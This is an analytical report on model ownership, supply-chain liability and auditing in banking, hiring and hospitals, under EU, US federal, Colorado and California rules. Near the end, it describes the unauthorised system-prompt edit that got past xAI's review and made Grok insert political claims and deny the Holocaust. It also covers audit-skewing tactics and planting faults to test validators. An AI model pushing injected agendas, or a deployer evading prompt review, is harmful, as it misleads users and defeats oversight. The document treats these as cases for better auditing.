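A bank that rents the model in its high-risk system is still the system's provider, even though it can't inspect this main component. From December 2027, the bank will have to document the system's risks, data and accuracy, and a regulator could fine it for a fault that arose when someone else trained the model. One can reasonably object that the Act requires the bank to produce evidence it holds little of.

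The Act requires firms further up the supply chain to share what they know. Article 53 already entitles the bank to basic documentation of a general-purpose model, with some exceptions for open-source models. Article 25 will also require a written agreement covering whatever else the bank needs to comply, and a supplier that doesn't cooperate will risk a fine.

The bank doesn't need the supplier's help to prove much of what it has to. Schnurr (2026) notes in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that the provider of a high-risk system can in principle test the finished system's performance independently, as the bank does with its paired applications. Information from the supplier helps the provider find out why a test failed and reveals weaknesses that its tests might miss.

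Training data is a harder problem. The Act sets quality criteria for the data used to build a high-risk system, and the bank can apply them to its own loan files. It is unclear how far the criteria extend to the trillions of tokens that another company used to train the base model. Schnurr suggests that suppliers describe the type and general content of their data, their quality checks and any results of bias tests, but the bank would still have to rely on the supplier's account for most of this.

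The Act's logging rules leave another gap. A system's provider must keep logs only if they are under its control, and Schnurr points out that the provider typically has no access to logs created behind an API. Schnurr proposes that suppliers share the relevant logs when the bank suspects a risk. A bank that runs the model on its own servers already has these logs.

The agreement may be hard to get. If the bank uses a model through a cloud company, it may have no contract with the model's developer. Schnurr would have each firm ask its direct supplier, which would pass the request up the chain. A supplier would owe this help only if it had a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, and it could usually prohibit high-risk uses in its terms.

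These limits make sense for a search engine, which may not know that a bank's agent is querying it. But they would be bad for a bank that downloads an open-weight model under a public licence, because the bank has no contract with anyone about its lending system. They also fit poorly with the Act, which deliberately keeps open-source general-purpose models within the rule. Schnurr's paper belongs to a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others. These organisations were not responsible for its contents, but large suppliers would benefit from a narrower duty.

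A supplier that has to cooperate can still protect its trade secrets. Schnurr suggests that the supplier could show the most sensitive material to a regulator or a trusted third party. The bank would then get an assurance instead of the evidence. The Act's phrase "technical access" could cover some of what commercial APIs don't provide, such as log probabilities or the ability to switch off a filter, but the bank would have to show that it needs this access to meet a specific duty.

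The sharing rules therefore address the objection fairly well for performance and known limitations, but less well for training data and logs. They also depend on the supplier accepting high-risk uses, so the bank should check the supplier's terms before it builds.

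## Responsibility under United States rules

The United States has no single statute like the EU's AI Act. A US bank is responsible for its lending model under credit and discrimination laws that predate language models by decades, and its supervisors add guidance on managing the risks. Employers that use software to screen job applicants are in a similar position, and some states have begun to add their own rules. Most of these rules govern the decision, so they apply to the organisation that rejects the applicant, whether it built or bought the model.

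### How banks checked models they couldn't open

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on managing models. Banks know it by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

SR 11-7 centered on validation, in which people who had not built a model and did not depend on it checked whether it worked. They assessed its design, monitored it in use and compared its predictions with what later happened. SR 11-7 applied the same principles to models from vendors. The bank was to ask the vendor how it had developed and tested the product, then validate its own use of the product. If the vendor kept the code secret, the bank had to rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs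 and observing the output) and benchmarking (comparing the model with another one). SR 11-7 also advised banks to keep as much knowledge in-house as they could, in case the vendor stopped supporting the product.

If the bank buys a credit score whose formula is secret, it can still test the score. It can increase the debt listed on an application in steps and check that the score falls. It can run its own scorecard on the same files and investigate the cases where the two disagree. It can also compare the vendor's predictions with actual defaults. If the vendor predicts that 4% of borrowers in a score band will default, the bank should see about 40 defaults among 1,000 of them, give or take 12. If 70 default, either the score is too optimistic or the economy has worsened.

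### The guidance that replaced SR 11-7

On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the three parts of validation. It holds vendor models to the same principles as internal ones, while acknowledging that a bank may not receive "the underlying code, data, or methodology" it would have for a model it developed itself. Sound practice includes understanding the vendor model's design, development data and performance, and checking its results against real outcomes. A bank that customises the model should also document, justify and evaluate its changes.

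Banks that build their own models may find the new guidance easier to satisfy in one way. Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, a consultancy's summary, says the guidance puts more weight on the quality of a review than on strict organisational independence. The people who validate a bank's own scorecard could then work closer in the organisation to those who built it. But the agencies still want "effective challenge" from objective experts who are independent enough to criticise the model and senior enough to get it changed.

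The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but it can also be relevant to smaller banks that use many complex models. It isn't binding on any of them. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to supervisory criticism. Under a footnote in the guidance, the agencies may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe practices that result from managing models badly. An examiner who finds that the bank never validated its scorecard can't criticise it merely for departing from the guidance, but can act if the scorecard led to unlawful refusals.

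The OCC has also limited its examiners' formal criticisms more generally. In August it released revised policies on "matters requiring attention", the notices that tell a bank to correct a problem. According to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*, the OCC will issue these notices only for conduct that meets a listed standard and will tailor them to factors related to financial risk. The OCC has proposed separate rules for notices about violations of law, which would presumably include discriminatory lending.

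### Why a scorecard is covered and a language model isn't

Another footnote in SR 26-2 puts generative and agentic AI outside its scope because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other kinds of AI, such as a conventional machine-learning model that predicts defaults, remain inside. The bank's lending system could therefore fall on either side:

| What produces the recommendation | Covered by SR 26-2? |
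|---|---|
| Scorecard the bank built | Yes |
| Scorecard from a vendor | Yes |
| Language model on the bank's own machines | No |
| Language model over an API | No |
| Scorecard that uses an income figure extracted by a language model | Scorecard yes, language model no |

A scorecard counts as a model because its points come from a statistical analysis of past loans, even though adding them up is simple arithmetic, which the guidance also excludes.

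Oddly, the newer guidance gives detailed advice on validating a model that fits on one page but not one with a trillion parameters. The older guidance, SR 11-7, did not make this distinction. IBM's comparison of the two describes SR 11-7 as covering AI generically, without explicit treatment, so a bank could reasonably have applied it to a language model that scored applicants.

The exclusion matters less than it appears to from the table, because SR 26-2 doesn't bind banks even where it applies. The agencies also expect a bank's own risk management to determine the controls for whatever the guidance leaves out. The bank is free to validate its language model in the same way as its scorecard, but checking predictions against outcomes would be harder. A scorecard can predict a default rate for each score, which the bank can compare with repayments, while a model that outputs only "approve"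 or "refuse" gives the bank much less to compare.

ProSight's *How SR 26-2 Changes the Model Risk Playbook* reports advice that banks should consider a separate policy for the excluded systems, with a process for evaluating AI inside third-party products. A bank may end up with a language model without choosing to use one, if a vendor adds it to software the bank already has.

### What still applies to a bank's language model

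The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, including its requirement to give refused applicants specific reasons, applies to lenders whatever technology they use. Examiners can also use the guidance on third parties that the three federal banking agencies issued in 2023. It covers a bank's relationship with a supplier from planning to termination, including due diligence before signing, contract terms such as audit rights, and monitoring afterwards. Under the guidance, using a supplier doesn't reduce the bank's responsibility to operate safely and obey the law.

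That guidance is more useful to a bank that rents a model than to one that downloads open weights and has no contract with the developer. The guidance may also change soon. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) lists proposed new guidance on third-party risk from 11 September and an extension of the comment period on 13 November.

In April the agencies said they would soon ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. As of 2 December, the OCC's list of bulletins contained no such request.

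On 4 November, the OCC (2026) published a framework for its examiners to evaluate banks' use of "super intelligence", its new term for AI following an executive order. The framework is mainly for generative and agentic systems, and credit decisions are the first use it mentions. Its 16 components include testing, vendor risk, and documentation and auditability. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework doesn't establish supervisory expectations for banks. It may still affect what examiners ask about.

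Under the framework, a bank may classify a system's risk by its potential consequences, how much authority people give it, and how closely they oversee it. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. By these criteria, the bank's lending model would be a high-risk use no matter whose machines it ran on, and renting it would add questions about the vendor.

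State examiners may ask smaller banks similar questions. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). The federal agencies excluded agentic AI, but some state attorneys general want Congress to include it in federal rules, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

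### Suing the vendor: Mobley v. Workday

The most important employment case so far tests whether a software vendor shares the employer's liability. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to handle applications. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but none of the employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability.

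US law distinguishes intentional discrimination from disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination against Workday but let the disparate-impact claims continue. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that she did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But federal discrimination law also covers an employer's agents, and Lin found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated to its software the traditional work of rejecting applicants and moving them forward. At that stage she had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't establish that the software discriminated.

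Chang argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that Workday can be an employer's agent even though the employer can't see or direct its decision rules. An agent normally acts under the control of whoever it works for, but what matters under the common law of agency is the right to control, even if nobody exercises it. The employer can still switch off a feature, audit the results, overrule a rejection or end the contract. Chang would treat vendors that take part in hiring decisions as agents, but not those that only supply a tool, such as a database with no scoring. A general-purpose model behind an API doesn't fit clearly into either group, because the employer may write the screening criteria and send them with each application while the model does the scoring.

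In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective action on age discrimination, which lets other applicants over 40 join. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 people have joined.

Workday disputes whether applicants can bring this kind of age claim. Two federal appeals courts have held that the age-discrimination statute protects employees, but not applicants, from disparate impact, according to HR Dive. The court in Mobley's district ruled otherwise in 2017, but Workday argued that this decision relied on a kind of deference to federal agencies that the Supreme Court has since ended. Lin replied that the decision did not depend on deference. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools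 on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in June 2026 she again refused to dismiss claims against the company.

On 10 November, Workday asked the judge to break up the age collective and to reject proposed classes that would also cover race, sex and disability. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday is in fact an agent or whether its tools are biased.

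### What the missing records show

More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, and each decides which features to switch on. In its November filings, Workday argues that for most of the 15,000 people in the collective, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. The applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. Their expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained from Workday contains no ages.

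Workday makes these arguments in its own defense, and the applicants may have answers to them. But they illustrate how hard it can be to audit a tool used by thousands of customers. An employer with its own screening tool could record which applicants the tool scored, which version scored them, and what a recruiter did next. A Workday customer could do the same if the software lets it export those details.

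An employer that never asks applicants their age can't directly compare how a hiring tool treats older and younger ones, even if it built the tool itself. Lenders have a similar problem, because Regulation B generally bars them from asking for an applicant's sex or race outside mortgage lending. They often estimate these from names and addresses, which adds error to comparisons of refusal rates.

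An employer that builds and runs its own screening tool faces discrimination claims alone, because there is no vendor for applicants to sue. Those claims may come from applicants more often than from the federal government. An executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for job discrimination, had already taken down its guidance on AI in hiring. Neither step changed the statutes, and private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination.

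### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that never took effect. It would have required deployers of high-risk systems to run risk-management programmes and carry out annual impact assessments. The AI company xAI challenged it in court, and on 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On 14 May the governor signed a narrower replacement, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The new law drops the annual assessment, which was the closest thing to a compulsory audit in the original.

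The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, including decisions on loans and jobs. It divides duties between developers and deployers. A developer has to give each deployer:

- a description of the tool's intended uses and its known harmful uses
- the categories of data used to train it, as far as the developer knows them
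- its known limitations
- instructions for using it, monitoring it and having a person review its output
- notice of updates likely to affect its results materially, including changes to model parameters and default settings

The last item addresses version drift, although it covers only effects that the developer knows about or reasonably should.

The deployer must tell people that it uses such a tool. Within 30 days of refusing an applicant, it must describe the part the tool played and explain how to request more information, including the tool's name, version number and developer. The applicant can correct wrong data and ask a person to reconsider the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable. The deployer must also keep records for three years to show that it complied. A lender doesn't have to send a second notice if the one it sends under federal credit law also meets Colorado's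 requirements.

A company that develops a tool only for its own use does not count as a developer. For the bank, this gives the following results:

| How the bank gets its lending system | Who is the developer? | Does anyone owe the bank documentation? |
|---|---|---|
| Buys a finished lending product | The vendor | Yes |
| Builds on another company's general-purpose model | Nobody, unless that company markets or contracts for such uses | Usually not |
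| Trains its own model | Nobody | No |

The bank is a deployer in every row. In the EU, a bank that builds its own lending system also takes on a provider's duties. In Colorado, it takes on no developer's duties, but it may lose the documentation that a vendor would have had to give it. A bank that wants documentation from the maker of a general-purpose model could try to have the contract name lending as a permitted use, since that could make the maker a developer under Colorado's law.

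The statute requires that the person who reconsiders a refusal have enough information to understand the main factors behind the tool's output, but it doesn't require anyone to disclose source code or weights for this purpose. The bank could identify those factors the same way it identifies the reasons for an adverse-action notice.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, if the attorney general thinks a violation can be fixed, the company usually gets 60 days to fix it before facing enforcement. The state budgeted $46,190 and two-fifths of a full-time post for the work in the first year. The detailed rules were still in draft in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a submission for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complains that businesses will see the final version only shortly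 before it applies. The attorney general has said that enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations", so a bank that makes an honest mistake may be less likely to face action.

### California's rules

California's new privacy regulations on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027, but they may not apply to the bank's system. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they cover only technology that substantially replaces human decision-making. A system falls outside the regulations if a person knows how to interpret its output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A loan officer would meet this test by studying each file, but not by approving whatever the model recommends. The state's privacy act also exempts much of the personal information covered by federal financial-privacy law.

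Under the regulations, a person can ask a business within their scope how its system processed her information to produce its output, including the parameters. This right is awkward for businesses that use language models, because a list of the model's weights would tell her almost nothing, even if the bank had them.

California's employment regulations cover vendors and records in more detail. Since October 2025, they have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. They also treat a company as an employer's agent if it carries out functions such as screening applicants on the employer's behalf, even through software. This definition resembles the theory in Mobley's case, but it is part of the state's own rules. If an applicant sues, whether the employer tested for bias can count as evidence.

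### Liability and proof

Buying a model does not release a deployer from responsibility under any of these rules. The bank is still the lender under federal credit law. If Mobley's theory succeeds, applicants will be able to sue a vendor as well as the employer. *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, warns that both can be liable for biased screening even if neither intended it.

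Buying can still reduce what the deployer pays. In a discrimination case under Colorado law, the court divides fault between developer and deployer according to their conduct. Suppose a vendor knew that its product was unreliable for part-time workers and left this out of the documentation, and the bank never tested for it. The court could assign part of the fault to each. If the bank had built the product itself, it would have no vendor to share the fault with. The vendor would also not be liable under this provision if the bank had used the product for a purpose the vendor never intended.

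Contracts can also move the cost to a vendor, if it agrees to compensate its customers for claims against them. Colorado's new law limits this by voiding clauses that protect a party from liability for its own discriminatory acts, so Holland & Knight (2026) advises companies to review their AI contracts immediately. The bank could still buy insurance.

In a disparate-impact case under Title VII, the burdens of proof are the same whether the employer built the tool or rents it. The applicant first has to show that a particular practice causes the disparity. If she can show that the parts of the process can't be separated, she may challenge the process as a whole. The employer then has to prove that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. If it does, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally useful alternative with less disparate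 impact.

An employer that built its own tool may find it easier to collect the evidence. It can rerun the applicant's file, remove one criterion at a time and measure how much each contributes to the disparity. But the applicant's lawyers can demand the employer's relevant material, which may include old versions of the tool, test results and messages between engineers. The same experiments could help the lawyers identify the practice that caused the harm, or find a fairer alternative that the employer did not adopt.

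## Whether organisations audit the models they own

The last premise of the case for building in-house is that owners use the advantages their access gives them. An owner can hand over test results in a lawsuit, for example, only if it has run the tests. Few organisations publish how they audit their language models. The best figures come from hospitals and financial firms, and many of these figures concern older kinds of AI.

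### Hospitals that build and hospitals that buy

Many US hospitals use both models they bought and models they built. Most of the evidence is about predictive models, which estimate, for example, how likely a patient is to be readmitted. They are more like credit scorecards than language models. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) report in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* that, among hospitals with such models, 80% used some from their electronic health record supplier, 52% used some from other outside suppliers, and 50% had developed some themselves.

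A model can work well where its developer tested it and fail in a hospital with different patients. The American Hospital Association, which runs the national survey behind these figures, therefore asks each hospital what share of its models it has checked on its own data. About half of hospitals responded in 2024. Among those that used predictive models, the answers were:

| Check | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | Some or few models, 2024 | "Don't know", 2024 |
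|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Monitoring after introduction | Not asked | 58% | 20% | 18% |

Only 3% to 5% of hospitals said they had checked none of their models, while far more didn't know. The chief information officer typically answered the questions, but checking was most often the job of a special committee (at 66% of hospitals) or department heads (60%). Some of the hospitals that didn't know may well have done the checks. But an audit has to leave evidence that another person can examine, and a check that the chief information officer can't confirm probably hasn't left much.

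A hospital that tests accuracy may still skip the other two checks. In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) found that 46.7% of hospitals in their slightly different sample from the 2024 survey did all three checks on most or all of their models, while 32.6% did none of them that consistently.

Nong and colleagues (2025) found in *Health Affairs* that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested them for accuracy on local data and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals that had developed their own models were more likely to report such tests, but so were hospitals with high operating margins and members of larger health systems.

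Differences in hospitals' money and size could produce this pattern even if building models had no effect on whether hospitals check them. Suppose that 70% of hospitals in large systems check their models and 40% of independent hospitals do, whether or not they build any, and that 60 of 100 system hospitals build models but only 20 of 100 independent ones do. Then 50 of the 80 builders check their models (62.5%), compared with 60 of the 120 non-builders (50%). The 12.5-point difference arises only because system hospitals are more likely both to build models and to check them.

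Staffing is harder to adjust for than size or income. Everson and colleagues had data on each hospital's size, ownership, teaching status and margins, but not on how many data scientists it employed. People who can build a model can often test one too, so a hospital may build and test models because it hired such people.

The survey also can't show whether hospitals check their own models more carefully than bought ones, because its questions cover all of a hospital's models together. In Everson and colleagues' sample, 48.2% of hospitals with predictive models had built some and 78.2% used some from their records supplier, so at least 55% of the hospitals that had built models also used their supplier's. A hospital with a good testing team might spend most of its effort on the supplier's models, which it knows less about.

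Organisations that buy models don't always check them less. Chang and colleagues found that hospitals using the market-leading health records company were more likely to report testing models locally for accuracy and bias than hospitals using its competitors. This may be because those hospitals are larger or because the company makes testing easier.

Hospitals have since added language models, which are harder to test. By 2025 generative AI had become more common in US hospitals than predictive AI, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. Some hospitals adopted it with little practice at checking simpler models. Everson and colleagues' figures imply that about 23% of hospitals using both predictive models and generative AI in 2024 did none of the three checks consistently.

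### How hospitals audited a model they couldn't open

A customer carried out one of the best-known audits of a medical model. Epic, whose records software runs in about half of US hospitals, sold them a proprietary model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and others, 2021) compared the model's scores with what then happened to patients at the University of Michigan's hospital.

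They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but in 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan the AUC was 0.63. With the alert threshold set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases, and about seven out of eight alerts were false.

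*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites other outside tests of the model, with AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital could not have known from Epic's or Michigan's figures how well the model would do on its own wards.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version used the same weights for patient data at every hospital, while the second is a different type of model that learns from local data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. Performance still varied widely between institutions, and most alerts were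 still likely to be false.

A model with a high AUC can still produce many false alerts because sepsis is uncommon. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and the model catches 40 of them but also flags 10% of the 950 patients without it. It would produce 95 false alerts and 40 true ones.

The hospital in Michigan could audit the model without its weights because it had records of the scores and of patients' outcomes, and people who knew how to compare them. The audit was also slow. The hospital stays in the study ended in October 2019, the paper appeared in June 2021, and the new version of the model came out 17 months after that. Owning the model would have let Michigan repair it sooner, but only after somebody had found the fault.

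### What financial firms say about their AI

The clearest survey evidence that firms understand their own models better comes from British finance. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports on a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the firms that used AI or planned to, 46% said they had only a "partial understanding" of the AI technologies they used, and 34% said they had a "complete understanding". The regulators attributed the partial understanding largely to third-party models, which firms said they understood less completely than models they had developed themselves.

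Firms may well be right about this, but understanding a model is not the same as auditing it, and the regulators did not test the firms' understanding. A bank that has studied its model closely may answer "partial" because it has found behaviour it can't explain, while another may answer "complete" because its staff wrote the code, even though nobody has tried the model on unusual applications. The regulators asked one question about all of a firm's AI, so there is no separate figure for models built in-house. Although 81% of firms already using AI had some method of explaining its outputs, far fewer claimed to understand it completely.

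The regulators repeated the survey in 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded, of which 105 answered every question. Third parties supplied 39% of all AI systems, up from 33% in 2024, and 53% of the systems firms considered most important. Limited transparency held back the use of third-party AI at 34% of firms.

Firms also seem to accept much about their third-party systems without checking it. Only 24% said they had a deep understanding of these systems, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances about safety, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey. The 24% can't be compared directly with the 34% from 2024, which covered every kind of AI.

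Of the firms that completed the 2026 survey, 94% had a company-wide policy or set of standards for AI, but only about half reported continuous monitoring, and about half reported reviewing their systems periodically. Suppliers' secrecy is unlikely to explain all of the missing checks, because most of the systems in the survey did not come from third parties, and a firm can monitor a model it built without anyone's permission.

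### The changes xAI missed

In 2025 xAI had about as much control over its chatbot, Grok, as a company can have. It had built Grok, ran it on its own machines and, since March, owned X, the social network where Grok replied to users' posts. In May, Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers to unrelated questions.

xAI's statement, quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, gives the cause. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody made an unauthorised change to the system prompt of the version of Grok on X, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI said this broke its internal policies.

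Users noticed the problem from Grok's answers, and xAI fixed it within hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. The company did not explain how someone had been able to make the change without anyone noticing at first. It already had a review process for changes to the prompt, but whoever made this one had got round it. IT-Online lists the controls that xAI then announced:

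- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on each change.
- It would add checks so that employees could not alter the prompt without a review.
- A team would watch around the clock for bad answers that the automated systems had missed.

This was at least the second such incident. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI blamed another unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some of its sources. In both cases the fault was in the prompt, which almost any deployer controls, including one that rents its model. A program that compared the live prompt with the last approved one every minute would have caught the May change before most users were awake, but studying Grok's weights would not have revealed it.

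The new controls did not prevent a third and worse incident in July, when Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI said an update to the code around the model, live for 16 hours, had made Grok echo extremist posts by users. The cause was again separate from the underlying language model, and the prompt was public by then.

Owners with more elaborate monitoring systems can have gaps too. In 2026, OpenAI extended its monitoring to training runs it had not been watching. These cases show that an owner with full access can learn about a serious fault from its users. They don't show that ownership makes failures more likely, since a company that rents its model can also forget to check its prompt.

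*xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations* reports that, after the May incident, Grok questioned the accepted number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, and that xAI attributed this answer to the same unauthorised change. That may be correct, but only xAI had the logs that could confirm it, and it had an obvious interest in attributing both incidents to a single problem.

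### When the builder is also the auditor

Builders know things about a model that an outsider would need months to learn, such as which data they left out and which tests it barely passed. But they also have reasons to approve it. A bank's development team may have promised the system by a certain date, and finding that it treats part-time workers unfairly could mean another year of work. Even without lying, the team can skew the audit by choosing an easy test, explaining away a bad result or stopping once it gets a good one.

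Repeating a test until a system passes makes the result less reliable. Suppose a bank's test on a fresh sample of applications catches an unfair system 80% of the time. If the bank runs the test once, an unfair system has a 20% chance of passing. If the team can draw a new sample after each failure, up to three samples in all, and reports only a pass, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

A customer testing a supplier's model has less of a conflict of interest than the organisation that built it. The University of Michigan researchers who tested Epic's sepsis model, for example, had no design of their own to defend. But customers aren't perfectly neutral, because the manager who chose the product may not want to hear that it fails.

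Banks usually have a separate team validate their models. Chang and colleagues compare hospitals' arrangements with the banks' "three lines of defense", in which the staff who use a model, a risk team and the internal auditors each check it. US regulators have long encouraged this separation, and validation teams can have real power. RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026) reports that when the Bank of England met banks and insurers in late 2025, one complaint was that cautious risk teams and traditional validation methods were slowing the introduction of AI.

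That complaint also shows the pressure on validators. They work for the same company as the builders, and executives who want the system in use can cut the validators' budget or replace them. Validation works better if the validators report to someone other than the head of development, write down the pass mark before seeing any results, and can block a release.

An organisation that owns its model has an advantage when it brings in an outside auditor, because it can open its weights, logs and training records without asking a provider. The auditor has no stake in the model, but usually wants the client's business again next year and so has an incentive to please. An owner such as a bank could weaken that incentive by appointing the auditor for a fixed term and having its board or a regulator choose the firm.

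Publication lets outsiders look for mistakes. It works best if the bank announces the test in advance and commits to publishing the results, because otherwise it can withhold failures. The bank also has to publish something that others can check. xAI publishes prompts on GitHub, for example, but readers can't easily confirm that Grok is using them. The bank could publish refusal rates and test methods without exposing any applicant's file, although a detailed description of the tests might help dishonest applicants.

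A bank can also test how well its auditors find faults by planting some, as the research on hidden behaviours did. Someone outside the validation team could add a penalty for part-time workers to the prompt in a test copy of the system, then see whether the team finds it. If the validators catch 5 of 20 planted faults, the bank knows that a clean report from them is weak evidence that a system has no faults. The surveys of hospitals and banks do not measure this detection rate. A bank that rents its model can run the test too, but one that owns the weights could also use fine-tuning to plant faults that are harder to find than a sentence in a prompt.

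### What a small deployer can afford

All of these safeguards require skilled people, who are scarce. In the 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, firms ranked the shortage of talent and skills as the second-largest non-regulatory constraint on their use of AI, after concerns about the safety, security and robustness of the models.

The cost of auditing a model is the greatest burden for small organisations because it is nearly the same however many decisions the model makes. Suppose a specialist who can test a language model and examine its internals costs $250,000 a year, including overheads, and a lender wants two so that one can check the other's work. That is $5 per application for a bank that decides on 100,000 applications a year, but $250 for a small lender with 2,000, which could be more than the profit on a modest loan.

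The computing for an audit costs relatively little, but someone also has to read the results. If a loan officer needs 15 minutes to judge whether a recommendation was right, reviewing 3,000 files takes 750 hours, or nearly half a working year. But the loan officer doesn't need to understand the model, and the lender already employs people who can do the review.

A firm that brings its model in-house also has to run the servers, install security updates, watch for faults in the serving software and decide whether to move to a newer model. In a small firm, the money for this may come from the same budget as testing. A lender that can afford only two technical staff would probably learn more about its loan refusals by renting a model and having one of them test it full-time than by having both keep its own model running. The case for running its own model is stronger if the lender already has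 engineers for other systems, or if an outside company can host the model under a contract that fixes the version and preserves the logs.

Small deployers can also share the expense. Nong and colleagues recommend programmes that give hospitals technical support, testing tools and training. Deployers can also work with a university. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers from a Houston medical school and the local public health system tested Epic's model in two county emergency departments. Several small lenders could pay one team to build test applications and examine a model they all use. RegAlert's summary of the Bank of England's meetings also mentions minimum standards for outside AI suppliers, which would spare each customer from asking the same basic questions.

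Organisations can share only part of the audit work, as the differences between hospitals using Epic's model show. A lender in a farming region may have many applicants with seasonal incomes, and a test set from city lenders could contain almost none. The shared team can supply the method and most of the cases, but the lender still has to add cases from its own applicants, run its own prompt and have someone read the results.
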